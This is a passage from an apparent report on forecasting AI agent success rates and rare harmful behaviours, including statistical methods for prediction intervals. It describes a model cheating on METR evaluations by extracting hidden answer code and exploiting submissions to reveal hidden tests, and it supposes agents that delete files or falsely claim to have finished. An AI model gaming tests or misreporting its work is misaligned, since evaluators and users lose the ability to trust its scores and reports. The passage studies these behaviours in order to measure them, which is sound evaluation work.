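That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every sound problem and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%. An agent could reach the forecast score of 87% only by passing some faulty tests, by luck or by remembering the expected answer. Even a nearly accurate forecast can therefore mislead an employer who reads the score as the share of real bugs an agent can fix.

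### How cheating changes a score

An agent can also raise its score in ways the test's designers did not intend. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

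METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest. At the pace Kwa and colleagues measured, horizons would take more than two and a half years to grow that much. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might be quite different in ordinary use.

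The horizon depends both on whether the agent can do the task and on whether it chooses to do it as intended, and a new environment could change either one separately. An agent that cheats wherever it can resembles the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, because its score looks normal until the shortcut disappears. In a job without hidden tests to exploit, its success rate might drop to that of a weaker but honest agent, or it might not if the agent could have solved the tasks honestly and cheated only because that was easier.

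### What an agent does when it fails

Success rates, and curves fitted to them, don't measure how an agent fails. If two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, one might stop and report the problem whenever it gets stuck, while the other might delete files or falsely claim to have finished.

The kinds of failure can also change as agents improve. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its runs, compared with only 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. These differences may be partly because o1 failed on harder tasks.

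An agent that succeeds more often can still do more harm. Suppose a new agent raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, but the share of failures that cause serious damage grows from 1% to 5%. Serious damage then occurs in 0.5% of runs, up from 0.2%, even though the agent fails half as often.

Rare behaviors are difficult to measure directly. If an agent does no damage in *n* independent runs, the highest rate *p* consistent with that record at the 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Seeing no damage in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1% at that level, but if a company starts a million runs a day, thousands of them could still cause damage.

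Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare behaviors from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's response would show the behavior, even if that probability is tiny, rather than waiting for the behavior to occur. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and they extrapolate this pattern to the much larger number expected in use. Their forecasts held up over as much as a thousandfold increase in prompts.

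An invented example shows why the largest probabilities matter. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a probability *p* of producing the behavior that is above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these levels, −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in a million will produce the behavior at least 6.5% of the time. A test with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would probably not have produced the behavior at all.

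The method assumes that the pattern among the most dangerous test prompts continues beyond them, and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Its forecasts therefore apply to a larger sample of similar prompts, not to prompts from a different distribution. Users who search for harmful prompts would violate the second assumption. An agent might also violate it, because its earlier actions determine much of the text it later responds to.

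### Practical rules for forecasters

A forecaster should fit a line only to agents of one family, and language-model agents belong to the same family only if they share a scaffold as well as a training method. The same Claude 3.5 Sonnet network scored 33% on SWE-bench with one scaffold and 62% with another. The results of Sinha and colleagues suggest also fitting models with a trained reasoning stage separately from those without one.

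The forecaster should then test several agents of that family under the intended shift, because rankings can change from one shift to another. The robot policy GR00T N1.7, for example, ranked first after a change of appearance but fourth after a change of instructions. If the agents will work where mistakes have serious consequences, the test should include tasks in which a single mistake can cause failure. The forecaster should also decide in advance how to count cheating, and record it separately from honest success.

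Repeating runs is worthwhile, but two runs per task are usually enough. In the earlier example, half of the two-hour tasks are easy and half are hard. With 100 runs in total, running 100 different tasks once each gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points for average success. Running 50 tasks twice each gives 6.3 points, and running 25 tasks four times each gives 8.4. Running 50 tasks twice loses little precision and lets evaluators estimate how often an agent that has succeeded once on a task will succeed again.

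Results should include the number of tasks that the agent always solved, sometimes solved and never solved. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest may work well for someone who can choose which tasks to delegate. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would be much less useful to that person, despite having the same average success rate. A table should also show what happened in the failed runs, because a forecast of damage depends on it.

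Intervals should be wide, especially for agents stronger than those already tested. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Long tasks are scarce in METR's data, where *how to game the metr plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours. Statistical settings add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) found that a penalty in its fitting procedure had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons.

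For a line fitted to *n* agents, the standard 95% interval for a new agent with ID score *x*, on probit axes, is

$$\hat y \pm t_{n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}} .$$

Here ŷ is the line's prediction, *s* the typical scatter around the line, *x̄* the average ID score of the tested agents, and *t*ₙ₋₂ a multiplier that is large when there are few agents. The last term under the root grows as the new agent's ID score gets farther from *x̄*.

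Suppose a line is fitted to five tested agents whose in-distribution success rates are evenly spaced on the probit scale from 31% to 93%, and the residual standard deviation is 0.15 probit units. For a new agent with an in-distribution success rate of 97.7%, the line predicts an out-of-distribution success rate of 84%, with a 95% prediction interval from 62% to 95%. With 20 tested agents spread over the same range, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 91%.

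Both intervals assume that the new agent follows the same linear trend as the others. If its developers trained it in a new way, the formula does not estimate how far it might deviate from that trend, so the forecaster has to run at least a few episodes in the new conditions to find out.
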